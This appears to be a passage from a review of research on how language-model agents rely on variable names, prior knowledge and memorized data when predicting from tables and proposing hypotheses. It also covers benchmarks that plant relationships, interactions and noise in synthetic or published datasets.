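In real data, the variable names and the example rows agree, so it's hard to tell which of them a prediction came from. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 tasks from textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles. One task concerns how far a rectangular beam bends under a load. This is proportional to 1/(width × depth³), so depth matters far more than width. Width equalled depth in every example row, so the model couldn't tell from the numbers which column was which. It then had to predict how far beams would bend when their width and depth differed.

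The researchers gave each task with the original names, with the two names exchanged, and with neutral labels. They scored the predictions with

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

where ŷ is the model's prediction, f is the formula under the original names, and u and v are two unequal sizes. A beam 100 wide and 200 deep bends a quarter as much as one 200 wide and 100 deep. A model whose two predictions have this ratio of 1/4 scores 1. If the ratio is 4, as though the columns had changed places, the score is −1, and if the predictions are equal it is 0.

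With the original names, the median score was between 0.61 and 0.98, depending on the type of formula. Swapping the names made the score negative, and replacing them with neutral labels brought it to 0. The example rows were the same in every condition, so the names alone determined the direction of the predictions.

In 12 of the tasks, the researchers then replaced some of the five examples with rows that contradicted the names. These rows had unequal sides and followed the formula with the roles exchanged. When the columns had neutral labels, the median score fell from 0 to −0.86 as the number of such rows rose to five. With the original names it started at 0.89 and reached only −0.24. The share of a prediction that comes from the names is

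w = (T_named − T_neutral) / (1 − T_neutral)

which is 0 if the names have no effect and 1 if the model ignores the examples. For the medians with five contradicting rows, w = (−0.24 + 0.86)/(1 + 0.86) = 0.33. It varied widely by task. For the shear strength of soil it averaged 1.00, and predictions followed the names even when every example contradicted them.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating. The names set a prior belief about the relationship, and each example then shifts it. In their model, the probability of the relationship that the names imply, after k contradicting examples, is

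P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − kb))

where a is the strength of the prior, in log odds, and b is the weight of one example. Suppose a = 3 and b = 1. The probability starts at 95%, drops to 50% after three contradicting examples and reaches 12% after five. Without informative names a is 0, so the probability starts at 50%. In a version with 20 examples per prompt, the researchers fitted this equation to cases with up to five contradicting rows and used it to predict cases with 8 to 20. The predicted influence of the names correlated with the actual influence at 0.87 or better for four of the models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, as the names had almost no influence on it in the first place.

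The equation describes how the predictions shift, but it doesn't show that the models weigh evidence well. The examples contain no noise, so anyone who knows the beam formula can tell which column is the depth from one row with unequal sides. The models often needed several rows.

Whether a strong prior helps depends on the task. Gemini 3 Flash gave the variable names the most weight (0.81 on average) and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least (0.04). When 20 examples were not enough to determine the roles of the inputs, Gemini's typical error was 17% and DeepSeek's was 46%. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing a model with a weaker prior when the data may well depart from established knowledge, as is often the case in research.

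### Reading the numbers alone

Language models can also predict from values without any names, but the evidence on how well they do so is mixed. In the experiment with 20 datasets, predictions without names improved steadily as the number of examples grew. They matched the conventional methods with five or ten examples, but with 25 or more they fell behind TabPFN, a neural network built for small tables.

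Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) report worse results in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 small tables with numbered columns and asked it to classify the remaining rows in one answer, without tools. The model scored 0.42 on average, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 means matching the best conventional method. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer rows at a time helped. When the researchers hid the correct answer among up to 60 other columns, the model nearly always found and copied it, so the table's layout wasn't the obstacle.

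Garnelo and Czarnecki varied the number of columns in a table by replacing the original columns with random mixtures of them. As the number of columns grew, eight conventional methods held steady or improved, while the language model got worse. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better than guessing on most datasets. With only two, it behaved much like a method that copies the label of the nearest example. The main results come from a single model, and Garnelo works for a company that builds competing models for tables, but the comparison with the conventional methods is fair.

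A discovery agent avoids much of this weakness by running a regression instead of predicting directly from the printed data, but the weakness still affects which regression it runs. The agent probably won't spot a pattern by reading a printout of 30 columns, so its first ideas have to come from the variable names or from statistics it has already computed.

### Causal questions with the names removed

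Names also matter when a question already supplies all the necessary numbers. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) took yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from the CLadder benchmark and replaced the variable names with placeholders such as X₁. In one question, an alarm rings with a probability of 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and the model has to decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "yes" with complete confidence with the original names, but switched to "no" with 55% confidence after the replacement.

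The average accuracy of five small models on questions about the effect of an intervention fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, where chance is about 50%. The average for nine larger models also fell, from 64.2% to 57.5%. Among the small models, accuracy fell most on subjects with familiar causal stories, by 21 percentage points for vaccines and 12 for smoking, but it rose on questions about water.

Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning when placeholders replace the familiar words. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, because the replacement damages some of the questions. In the coffee example, "drinking" became a placeholder while "drink" stayed, so the model had to work out what "X₂ coffee" meant. As a check, Yu and Zhou applied the same replacement to questions that already used made-up words, and accuracy didn't change. But the small models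 were already near chance on those questions, so their accuracy had little room to fall. It also had little room to fall on the questions about plain observation, where it was only 50.8% with the real names.

The low scores on made-up words are better evidence than the absence of a drop. They suggest that these models couldn't do the reasoning without familiar content, even when the sentences were unaltered. The larger models lost about 30 points on CRASS and about 18 on e-CARE, but the procedure there replaced every noun, which may have made some questions unanswerable. Nearly all the models also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder. The results therefore apply more to a model's quick judgement of plausibility than to an agent that can do calculations.

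### Networks that the models recognize

Causal discovery is the task of drawing a network of arrows from causes to effects. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, combined language models, which were given only variable names and descriptions, with statistical algorithms, which were given only data. On 26 published networks, the algorithms detected 80% of the true links and the language models 60%. Of the links they detected, the language models gave the right direction for 96% and the algorithms for 77%. This difference makes sense, because data can show that rainfall and crop yield are related, but anyone who knows what the words mean can tell which causes the other.

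The result would be much less interesting if the models had memorized the networks, so Kitson and Constantinou tried to make the networks harder to recognize by disguising the variable names. In the well-known Asia network about lung disease, for example, "asia" became "endemic_travel". They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate, from 0 to 10, how easily someone could identify each network from the disguised version. Four famous networks (Alarm, Child, Hailfinder and Sachs) still scored 9. The model recognized Alarm partly because it has 37 variables, and it could match the disguised names in the well-known networks to the originals. The disguise worked better for obscure networks, and the score for one about crop mildew fell from 7 to 2.

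These ratings are a model's opinions, and they are noisy. A network about barley scored 8 with its variable names disguised and only 4 with its real names. The ratings had almost no correlation with how much the language models improved a network. This is mildly reassuring, but with such noisy ratings and 26 networks, a real connection could easily go unnoticed.

Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, used a simpler check. They gave GPT-4o the name of a dataset and the title of its paper, and asked it to list the variables. It reproduced all 11 names in the Sachs dataset on protein signalling, but no more than four for any of five other datasets, so they left Sachs out of their main conclusions. But a model can know a relationship between variables without being able to list the column names, so a low score doesn't prove that the dataset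 is new to it.

Renaming variables can make a familiar dataset harder for a language model to recognize, but the model may still recognize it if the new names keep their meaning, and removing the meaning also removes useful knowledge. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) renamed variables after random animals, colours or atoms. Its method, which combines a language model with statistical discovery, was scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding true arrows while penalizing false ones. On the Asia network, the method's F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.67, about the level of purely statistical methods. A baseline that relied on the model's memory of the network fell from 0.71 to 0.22. This test can't separate memory from understanding, because both depend on the names.

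In *DMCD* (2026), researchers replaced the variable names with X₁, X₂ and so on but kept reworded descriptions of what the variables meant. The system still produced good networks, with F1 of 0.79 on one environmental dataset and up to 0.88 on computer-monitoring data. It seems to have worked from the variables' meanings without needing their exact labels, although the Alarm case shows that a reworded description can still reveal which dataset it comes from.

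### How memorized data confound the tests

If a model has memorized a table, it can use the column names to recall the answers. Hiding the names then lowers its score, just as it would if the model had used them to form sensible expectations. Researchers usually check that the test rows were not in the training data, but this check often misses near-duplicates.

Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, searched the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model that other researchers had trained on about 4 million tables. They found all 753 rows of a test set on women's employment, including the answers, under slightly different column names ("k618" instead of "kids618"). The model's accuracy on that set was 99.6%. Another test asked for the day of the week of an exercise session. None of its rows appeared in the training data, but 844 records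 in unrelated tables gave the weekday for one of the dates, so the model could have seen that answer without seeing the test set.

Popular teaching datasets are especially risky because models may have memorized them. Gorla and Puduppully cite earlier research which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized the entire iris and wine datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for memory by removing every example of one class and asking the model to label rows of that class. A method that learns only from the examples can't produce a label it has never seen, but Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the iris and breast-cancer rows almost perfectly, even without column names. This suggests memory but doesn't prove it, because a model could also notice that the rows look unusual and guess the missing label.

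Memory also seems to affect the ideas a model proposes. In *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration* (2025), language models suggested new columns that might improve predictions, such as combinations of existing ones. The researchers measured each model's familiarity with a dataset by asking it to continue the file from a random row. With the basic method, the suggestions helped more on familiar datasets. Guidance on how to reason helped most on unfamiliar ones, so good ideas did not come only from knowledge of the data.

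Synthetic data with a planted relationship would rule out memorization, since no model can have seen it. But *Talking Trees* (2025) objects that made-up columns have no real meaning, so such a test also removes the knowledge an agent is supposed to use. It proposes keeping the real task and giving the agent the true description of the dataset, no description, or a misleading one copied from another dataset.

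### Codes, units and proxies

Column names in real tables are rarely as clear as "systolic_bp". Suppose that the blood-pressure table came with the columns "trt", "cr" and "bp_chg" and no description. An agent would probably guess treatment, creatinine and change in blood pressure, but each guess leaves something open:

- In "trt", 1 could stand for the drug or for the placebo. The wrong choice reverses the finding.
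- A creatinine of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre is the same as 106 micromoles per litre. If the agent defines impaired kidneys as "cr above 1.5" and the column is in micromoles, every patient counts as impaired and the interaction can't show up.
- Creatinine is only a proxy for kidney function. It also rises with muscle mass, so a drug that seems to work better in patients with impaired kidneys may in fact work better in muscular ones.

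A wrong guess about what a code means has much the same effect as a shuffled name, and a wrong unit resembles the rescaled condition. The experiment with 20 datasets suggests that misreading a code does more harm than getting a unit wrong. The regression runs without an error message in either case.

Models do better when the variables are well documented. When Batool and colleagues removed the variable descriptions from their system's prompts, F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.65 on an Alzheimer's dataset and from 0.81 to 0.69 on a cerebral palsy dataset. *Columbo* (2025), which describes a system for spelling out abbreviated column names, reports that models do worse on tables that aren't public, and that context such as the table's name improves their guesses. A laboratory's private spreadsheet, with abbreviations that only its owners use, is therefore harder for models to interpret than most benchmark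 tables.

### From predictions to hypotheses

Variable names help a hypothesis-generating agent most when data are scarce. For example, a table with 20 columns and only 50 rows has far too little data to test every pair of variables reliably. The agent can use the names to judge which pairs are plausibly related and often which variable is the cause. However, the relationships that seem plausible are usually ones people already believe exist. An agent that starts with these will tend to propose textbook hypotheses, and it may be slow to drop one when a few rows contradict it.

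This is partly an extrapolation, because most of the studies measured predictions or answers to set questions, and an agent can be bad at predicting a number but good at suggesting what to investigate. A direct test would hide a table's column names, let an agent propose hypotheses, and compare their quality with those it proposes when it can read the names. No study appears to have done all of this, but *StructSynth* (2025) did part of it. Its system proposes which columns depend on which and then generates artificial data, and the researchers reran it with generic column names. A score for the usefulness of the artificial data fell from 0.865 to 0.850 on one dataset and from 0.560 to 0.462 on another, but the researchers didn't score the proposed dependencies.

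*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) scored the conclusions of agents that analyse genetic data. Agents that could see the gene names chose the right answer 87% of the time without looking at any data. Hiding the names reduced this to 27%, near chance, but hardly changed accuracy when the agents had the data. The researchers then reversed the evidence in the data. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the names and in 93% when they couldn't. The agents could evidently read the data, but familiar names often stopped them from accepting what it showed. Hiding the names also removes other cues, so the researchers call competition from prior knowledge an important explanation, though perhaps not the only one.

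*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) examines the proposals themselves, but it changes the data instead of the names. The researchers reversed the real relationships in a table of wildlife observations by altering the times, places and species information, then classified each hypothesis by whether it came from the model's prior knowledge or from the data. The model kept proposing hypotheses drawn from its prior knowledge of ecology, and the share based on the data shrank as the search went on. A step in which the model reviewed earlier results raised that share. Tests on held-out data rejected most of the proposals, and those that survived matched the altered data.

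In that experiment, prior belief led to wasted tests but not to false discoveries, because it did not hold in the held-out data. Held-out rows are less of a safeguard in an ordinary table when a popular belief rests on a confounder, because they normally share that confounder.

How strongly a system favours familiar ideas also depends on how it searches and which model it uses. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) tested an agent on altered laws of physics and found that it went back to the textbook versions without the components that kept its hypotheses diverse and stable. In *SciGame* (2026), by contrast, GPT-6 Astra solved more than 95% of the games in one comparison at the first step, whether the laws were real or altered. Astra is newer than the five models Ma and colleagues tested, so their estimates of how strongly names bias a model may already be too high for the best systems. However, Astra's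 result may not carry over to a dataset of 50 patients with a column called "cr", because a game with a definite hidden law gives much clearer feedback.

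## Tests with planted relationships, interactions and noise

In an ordinary table, nobody knows how many relationships there are to find, so a statistician can check the ones an agent reports but can't tell how many it missed. With synthetic data, the experimenter writes the rules, generates the rows from them and hides the rules from the agent. Recall is the share of these planted relationships that the agent finds, so an agent that finds 9 of 20 has a recall of 45%. Precision is the share of the agent's proposals that are true.

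Planted relationships don't have to be equations. The survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes InsightBench, whose designers planted 475 "insights" in 100 business tables. The agent receives only a loose goal, such as analysing trends in incidents, and its score depends on how many insights it recovers.

### Why interactions are hard to find

Suppose that the drug from the earlier example lowers blood pressure by 5 units in patients with impaired kidneys and raises it by 5 in an equal number of patients with normal kidneys. The average fall in blood pressure, with 100 patients per cell, might be:

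| | Normal kidneys | Impaired kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10 | 5 |
| Drug | 5 | 10 |

The average outcome is 7.5 for treated and untreated patients alike, and also for patients with normal and impaired kidneys. A scan that correlates each column with the outcome therefore finds zero correlation for both treatment and kidney function, and discards the only two columns that matter. A regression without a product term also misses them. With the product term, the interaction is 10, as large as in the original example. Statisticians call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or", because the outcome is high when exactly one of two conditions holds (here, taking the drug and having normal kidneys).

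Effects seldom cancel exactly in practice, but partial cancellation can also mislead. If only one patient in ten had impaired kidneys, the average drug effect would be −4, and the scan would show the drug as harmful and miss the patients it helps.

A common shortcut, the heredity assumption, fails on the same table. With this shortcut, as *LIT-LVM* (2025) explains, the analyst first selects the variables that have effects of their own, then looks for interactions only among those. The alternative is to test every combination. Thirty columns give 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which a computer can easily test. *LIT-LVM* cites a method that ranks millions of pairs among thousands of columns.

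Noise is harder to overcome. Suppose again that individual falls have a standard deviation of 10 units. In a table of 400 patients, the average effect of the drug has a standard error of 1. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on fewer patients, so its standard error is 2. Estimating an interaction of three variables would divide the patients into eight groups of 50 and give a standard error of 4. Each additional variable doubles the standard error, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many patients.

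*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) presents a method that fits models to small random pieces of a table. It proves that the method finds two variables that matter only through their interaction if their joint effect is strong enough. This condition is restrictive because few pieces contain both variables. If each piece contains 6 of 30 columns, 20% of the pieces contain the drug, but only 3.4% contain both the drug and kidney function.

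### What scans, trees and language models contribute

A decision tree divides the rows by one column at a time, using the split that best separates high outcomes from low ones. In the table above, neither the drug nor kidney function helps as a first split, so the tree may well start with an irrelevant column. But once it has split on the drug, the effect of kidney function is clear in each half. Methods that combine many trees therefore tend to detect such interacting pairs if there are enough rows. Neural networks trained on many tables can also help find them. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, extracted interactions from such a network and added them to a simpler model, which improved its predictions.

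A language model can propose an interaction between the drug and kidney function because both appear in its training text, even if neither column alone correlates with the outcome. But it may equally propose plausible interactions that aren't in the data.

*Searching for What Matters* compares these approaches on the same tables. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, takes column names and distributions of values from 15 public datasets on subjects such as health and finance, and generates new rows from 351 planted mechanisms. Each table has 53 to 65 columns and at least a million rows. In 71 of the mechanisms, the direction of an effect reverses depending on the value of another variable, and 57 apply only to a subgroup. The tables also contain decoys, which are columns that correlate with a cause but have no effect on the outcome.

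To score a proposal, the evaluator changes the variable in the hidden model that generated the data and measures the effect on the outcome. A correct proposal therefore counts towards precision even if it isn't on the list of planted mechanisms. A proposal must also have the right form and conditions, and an effect size within 10% of the true one.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each column with the outcome | 0.00 | 0.01 |
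| Scan for unusual subgroups | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Language model with summaries and 1,000 rows, no code | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Tree-based model, then a language model | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The scan's recall is near zero partly because it can produce only hypotheses that the outcome rises or falls with a column, and most of the planted mechanisms are more complicated. The language models' recall may be inflated because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms after reading the column names, and every method with a language model used the related Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could probably predict some of what Opus would propose. The tree-based model raised recall from 0.33 to 0.40, but the researchers attribute this mostly to a larger number of proposals. Precision improved most when the agent could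 test its ideas on the full table.

HypAgent missed 172 of the mechanisms. In 53 cases it never identified the relevant variable. In the other 119 it identified the variable but got the form of the relationship wrong (87) or the size of the effect wrong (32). Refinement on the full table was its most valuable step, and recall fell by 0.36 without it. Increasing the number of columns from 50 to 100 lowered F1 from 0.61 to 0.45.

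HypAgent would also miss the interaction in the altered example. Before refinement, it drops any candidate variable that alone explains less than 2% of the outcome's variation. The drug and kidney function each explain 0%, so HypAgent would discard both before fitting a product term.

Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SleuthBench*, tested XOR patterns directly. They planted effects in six public tables of 1,000 rows, on subjects such as bike rentals and house prices, and used a separate program to check that each effect was detectable and unambiguous. In each question, they told the agent what to find, such as the pair of columns with the strongest interaction. Six recent models, all able to run Python, correctly answered 83.8% of the questions about data quality but only 41.9% of those about how columns affect the outcome. On the questions about effects, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.9%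 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 18.8%. These figures combine questions about single columns and pairs, though five of the nine question types concern pairs.

The researchers then gave the agents ready-made statistics, including the output of a tree-based model that estimates the effect of each column and of selected pairs. The score on questions about effects rose to 68.0%. Evidently, most of the models could recognize an effect when they saw it but had more trouble choosing an analysis that would reveal it. The wording of the question mattered for the same reason. Without the ready-made statistics, the models scored 51.0% when a question used statistical terms and 32.8% when it described the same problem in business language. One of the researchers helped develop the tree-based method, but the comparison is fair because each model answered the same questions with and without it.

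In one failed test, on a table of road traffic, the planted pair was month and temperature, but GPT-5.6 Luna chose month and weather description. It had compared pairs by mutual information, which measures how much two columns together reveal about the outcome. The 12 months and 28 descriptions form 336 combinations, so 1,000 rows leave about three for each, and averages of three rows vary a lot by chance. Jia and colleagues suggest that this noise made the wrong pair look strong.

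### Rules hidden in text

The HypoBench collection varies the difficulty of planted rules more systematically. Its 194 datasets cover seven real domains, such as hotel reviews and retweets, and five synthetic ones: presidential elections, personality, college admissions, shoe sales and marine ecosystems. Most of the synthetic rules take one of two forms. In a logistic rule, each feature of a case adds to or subtracts from the score of each possible outcome, and the probability of outcome c is

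P(c) = e^(β_c · z + α_c) / Σ_k e^(β_k · z + α_k)

where z records which features are present, β_c holds their weights for outcome c, and α_c is a constant. In a decision-tree rule, the outcome depends on a sequence of conditions, and the depth of the tree is the number of conditions in the longest sequence. Liu and colleagues made the tasks harder by flipping up to 30% of the outcomes, raising the number of relevant features to as many as 20, deepening the trees from one level to four, or adding up to ten irrelevant features as distractors.

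Their hypothesis discovery rate is

discovery rate = (true features found / all true features) × (average correctness of the relationships for the features found)

GPT-4o judges whether each feature matches and rates each relationship from 0 to 1. The discovery rate is the share of features found multiplied by their average rating. If a rule has four features and an agent finds three, with ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0, the rate is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Averaging the ratings over all four features, with 0 for the missed one, gives the same result. Wrong extra hypotheses don't lower the score. GPT-4o agreed fairly well with two human annotators on 100 pairs of hypotheses, but the annotators agreed more closely with each other.

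The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have long since surpassed all four. With HypoGeniC, the best of the methods that work from data alone, the DeepSeek model recovered 93.8% in the base case, which has one feature, one level, no noise and no distractors. At the deepest tree setting, the best model recovered only 38.8%. Noise and distractors reduced DeepSeek's recovery to 40.0% and 38.3%, respectively.

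Two-level trees caused no such trouble, and Llama even improved, from 87.5% to 100%. Interactions can be hard to find, but the features in a typical rule here are each easy to spot alone, unlike the drug in the altered example. One such rule is that a student with an A in mathematics and at least one publication gets in. If half the applicants have an A and half, independently, have a publication, then 50% of those with an A get in and none of the others do. The scoring is also lenient, since a hypothesis that mentions only one of the two conditions misses the interaction but still scores 0.5.

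OpenAI's o3, a later reasoning model, received all the training data at once, but its score also fell steeply as the trees got deeper, from 1.00 at depth 2 to 0.45 at depth 3 and 0.25 at depth 4. At depth 3 it still beat HypoGeniC with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.30. On the subset of datasets it attempted, o3 found 99% of the true features, but its average rating for relationships was 0.52. Across all difficulty settings, HypoGeniC similarly found at least 93% of the features, but its relationship ratings were below 0.5. HypAgent had the same weakness on a different benchmark with much larger tables.

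Liu and colleagues also reversed the admission rules so that, for example, students with an F in mathematics were admitted. All the models except GPT-4o-mini still recovered the simplest reversed rules. With more features or deeper trees, the average discovery rate fell below 15%. The models' prior expectations apparently did the most harm when the data were also hard to interpret.

These scores don't transfer directly to tables. Most of the synthetic datasets consist of short posts, so the model has to infer from sentences about tax cuts or gun rights that "policy stance" is a variable. In a table, that variable would already be a named column. The admission and shoe tasks are closer to a table because they list a person's attributes. Three of the four models scored 100% on base-level shoe sales, while the best base-level results in the election and personality tasks were 66.7% and 48.3%.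 HypoGeniC also doesn't let the model run a regression, so a discovery agent with a code interpreter has an advantage that HypoBench doesn't measure.

### Tables with invented columns

The synthetic part of DiscoveryBench has 903 tasks, with a name and description for each column. Majumder and colleagues had a language model invent 48 subject areas, such as ancient architecture, and a hypothesis in each. The model then worked backwards from the target, inventing the variables that determine it, the variables that determine those, and a short formula for each step. A program generated values for the variables without formulas and calculated the others from them. It also added unrelated columns, noise and missing values. The researchers made the tasks harder by removing more of the intermediate columns.

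The agent receives the table, the descriptions and a question with one part of the hypothesis missing. GPT-4 splits the agent's answer and the correct one into contexts, variables and relationships, and the score is

match = context match × average of (variable match × relationship accuracy)

where the average covers the parts of the answer whose context is right. The context and variable matches are F1 scores. Relationship accuracy is 100 for an exact match, 50 for a broader claim that includes the correct one, and 0 otherwise.

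The same mistake can get different scores depending on how the correct answer is written. Suppose an agent analyses the original blood-pressure table and concludes only that the drug lowers blood pressure. If the correct answer covers all patients and lists kidney function as a variable, the agent has named two of three variables, for an F1 of 0.8. If the judge also treats the agent's claim as a broader version of the correct one, the score is 1 × 0.8 × 50 = 40. If the correct answer instead puts "patients with impaired kidneys" in the context, the contexts don't match and the score is 0.

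Scores were low in 2024. The best agent without feedback, GPT-4o writing all its code in one go, averaged 14.1 out of 100, and DataVoyager with the same model averaged 5.7. An agent that could see its score and try again reached 23.2 with Llama-3. The scores are weak evidence about current agents because these models are old. A language model invented both the column names and the formulas, so another model might guess some answers from the names. The researchers tested guessing without data only on the tasks from real studies.

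### Variables that no column records

In all of these tables, the columns contain what an agent needs to state the rule, or at least to calculate it. Science often requires a variable that nobody has recorded. *UltraDiscovery* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with an interactive world instead of a table. The agent moves between five areas, reads instruments and intervenes on visible objects. A tutorial first teaches it a theory in which each object acts independently, and the theory is exactly right for the tutorial's examples. In fact, objects with the same hidden label are a single individual that acts through them in turn. Each area shows an anomaly with a plausible local explanation, but only the hidden label explains all the anomalies.

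The agent has 200 actions. At the end, it must predict what three instruments will read after an intervention it has never seen. A scripted route gathers enough evidence in only 39 actions.

On average, eleven models rejected the theory they had been taught in 46% of the episodes where they had to find the replacement themselves. They didn't propose the hidden label in any of those episodes. When the researchers described the hidden law in general terms, the models intervened about three times as often but made only about one more of the 18 possible findings. Two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, made about twice as many findings as the eleven models but didn't propose the label unaided. No system predicted all three readings within 200 actions. Fable did so once, when given 600 actions, a description of the law and evidence the researchers had already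 arranged.

The test uses a single invented world, and Li and colleagues have no human results for comparison. Requiring three exact numbers is also strict, as one Fable episode got two right and missed the third by one. Still, agents analyzing tables can face the same gap between rejecting a theory and replacing it. An agent might establish that the drug's effect varies between patients for reasons that none of the columns explains. Proposing what to measure next is a separate task that benchmarks with complete tables don't test.

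A smaller experiment in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* also suggests that extracting variables is difficult. The researchers planted eight patterns in a collection of images of coloured shapes with accompanying data. The system found both patterns that involved only the data, but just one of the six that required extracting something from the images.

### Held-out accuracy as a measure of explanation

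Real datasets have no list of true rules to compare hypotheses with, so researchers need another measure of explanatory power. Liu and colleagues mainly use held-out accuracy, the share of held-out cases that a language model predicts correctly when it applies the finished hypotheses.

This measure penalizes hypotheses that fit only the rows they came from or are too unclear for another model to apply. But the result also depends on the model that applies them. On the real tasks in HypoBench, Qwen's hypotheses gave an accuracy of 78.0% when Qwen applied them, 68.3% when Llama did and 64.7% when GPT-4o-mini did. Llama scored 66.9% without any hypotheses and 64.5% with those GPT-4o-mini had written. So accuracy means little without a baseline from the same model with no hypotheses, and it is worth testing the hypotheses with more than one model.

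A model can predict well without producing an explanation. Liu and colleagues also trained a small Llama model directly on the real tasks. It produced no hypotheses, yet it predicted new cases from the same sources with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the best hypotheses. On cases from different sources, its accuracy fell to 77.3%, about the same as that of the best hypotheses. The hypotheses held up better when the data changed, which counts in their favour.

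A readable hypothesis can also predict well without explaining anything. The planted rule in HypoBench's marine dataset is that daily sunlight increases with the clarity of the water, particularly when there are few clouds. Clear water may well help to predict sunlight, but it doesn't cause it. Prediction error and discovery rate also ranked GPT-4o-mini's hypotheses differently on this dataset. The hypotheses it revised repeatedly had the lowest error (0.214) and a discovery rate of 0.5, while those it wrote without seeing any data had a larger error (0.306) but a higher discovery rate (0.625). The researchers found the relationships in this task hard to rate and trust the prediction error more, so the different rankings aren't strong evidence against either measure.

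Held-out accuracy can undervalue a true hypothesis too. In the altered blood-pressure table, with a standard deviation of 10 within each cell, the interaction explains only about 6% of the variation between patients. Knowing it reduces the typical prediction error from 10.3 units to 10.0. A ranking by accuracy would probably put this hypothesis near the bottom, although a doctor could use it to identify which patients the drug will harm. In such cases, testing the predicted difference between groups on the held-out patients is more informative than measuring the accuracy of individual predictions.

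Even that test can't rule out confounding, and one of OpenHypBench's decoys would pass it. The decoy is exposed only when the evaluator changes its value and the outcome stays the same. *UltraDiscovery* likewise requires the agent to predict the result of an intervention it has not observed. Both benchmarks can test interventions because the researchers control the process that generates the data. For a real drug, the equivalent would be a trial that randomly assigns patients with normal and impaired kidneys to the drug or a placebo.

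## Benchmarks built from published research

When researchers plant a relationship in a dataset, they know the right answer for certain, but both the relationship and the data are invented. Published studies supply known answers about real data. To turn a study into a test, researchers hide part of one of its findings, give the agent the dataset, and compare the agent's answer with the full finding.

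DiscoveryBench, the source of some of the synthetic tasks in the previous section, also has 264 tasks that Majumder and colleagues based on more than 20 published papers. The papers cover sociology, biology, economics, engineering, the humanities and meta-science (research about research).

### From a finding to a question

The researchers had to reproduce each finding before they could ask an agent for it. They began with papers that used well-known public datasets. Each paper based on the National Longitudinal Surveys took them 15 to 40 hours, and a biodiversity dataset took up to 90. About 30% of these attempts failed. They then looked through 785 entries in Zenodo, a public research archive. More than 85% had missing code, code that was hard to translate into Python, or data that weren't open. They shortlisted 14 repositories, and only 3 passed all their checks.

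This effort makes the answers fairly trustworthy, because a second analysis reproduced each finding. It also skews the selection towards fields with open data and ordinary statistical tools. The researchers left out forecasting and simulation because these took too long to reproduce, so the natural sciences have fewer tasks than the social sciences.

The researchers then hide the context, the variables or the relationship of each finding. For example, one study found that socioeconomic status had a larger effect on finishing college for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). If the relationship is hidden, the agent has to find how the effect compares between women and men. As in the synthetic tasks, some findings also have a harder version without an intermediate column, such as BMI, which the agent then has to calculate from height and weight.

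### A task about land use

One task asks how urban land use affected the invasion of different types of introduced plants in Catalonia. The table has no column for land use. It has "habitat type", with values such as croplands, wetlands and urban, and separate columns for plants that people introduced through gardening, through farming and forestry ("agriforest"), or by accident. A good analysis goes roughly as follows:

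1. Match "land use" to the habitat column and "types" to the columns for how the plants arrived.
2. Rearrange the data to compare combinations of habitat and plant type.
3. Check whether any predictors overlap so much that a regression can't separate their effects.
4. Fit a phylogenetic regression, which allows for the fact that closely related species tend to be alike and so aren't independent observations.
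5. Compare several versions of the model and keep the one that fits best without needless terms.

The reference answer is that urban land use increased invasion by agriforest plants more than by gardening plants. Reading a few rows would not reveal this. In the excerpt that Majumder and colleagues print, the urban row has a 2 for gardening and a 0 for agriforest, which suggests the opposite. An agent could also go wrong by skipping step 4 and fitting an ordinary regression, which would run without an error message.

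GPT-4 scores the answers with the same formula as in the synthetic tasks, so an answer with the wrong context scores 0 even if the rest is right. In this task the context includes both urban land use and the two plant types. An agent that reports only that urban land use increased invasion by introduced plants would probably score 0 for missing the context. An agent that gets the comparison backwards would also score 0, although its answer is worse.

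The scoring can be strict about missing detail. One question asked which format people use most to document requirements in machine-learning projects. The agent correctly answered notebooks but scored only 50, because the reference answer also gave the percentage and its confidence interval. On an archaeology question, by contrast, "the 10th century BCE" earned 100 against a reference answer of around 1000 BCE.

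Majumder and colleagues made the reference answers this specific so that agents couldn't reach them by luck. GPT-4 applied the rules reliably. In a check of 200 examples, it was right at least 94% of the time on each step, and its rankings of 100 pairs of answers matched those of human annotators 95% of the time. The rules themselves make the scoring harsh, so a score of 25 doesn't mean that three quarters of an agent's answers were false.

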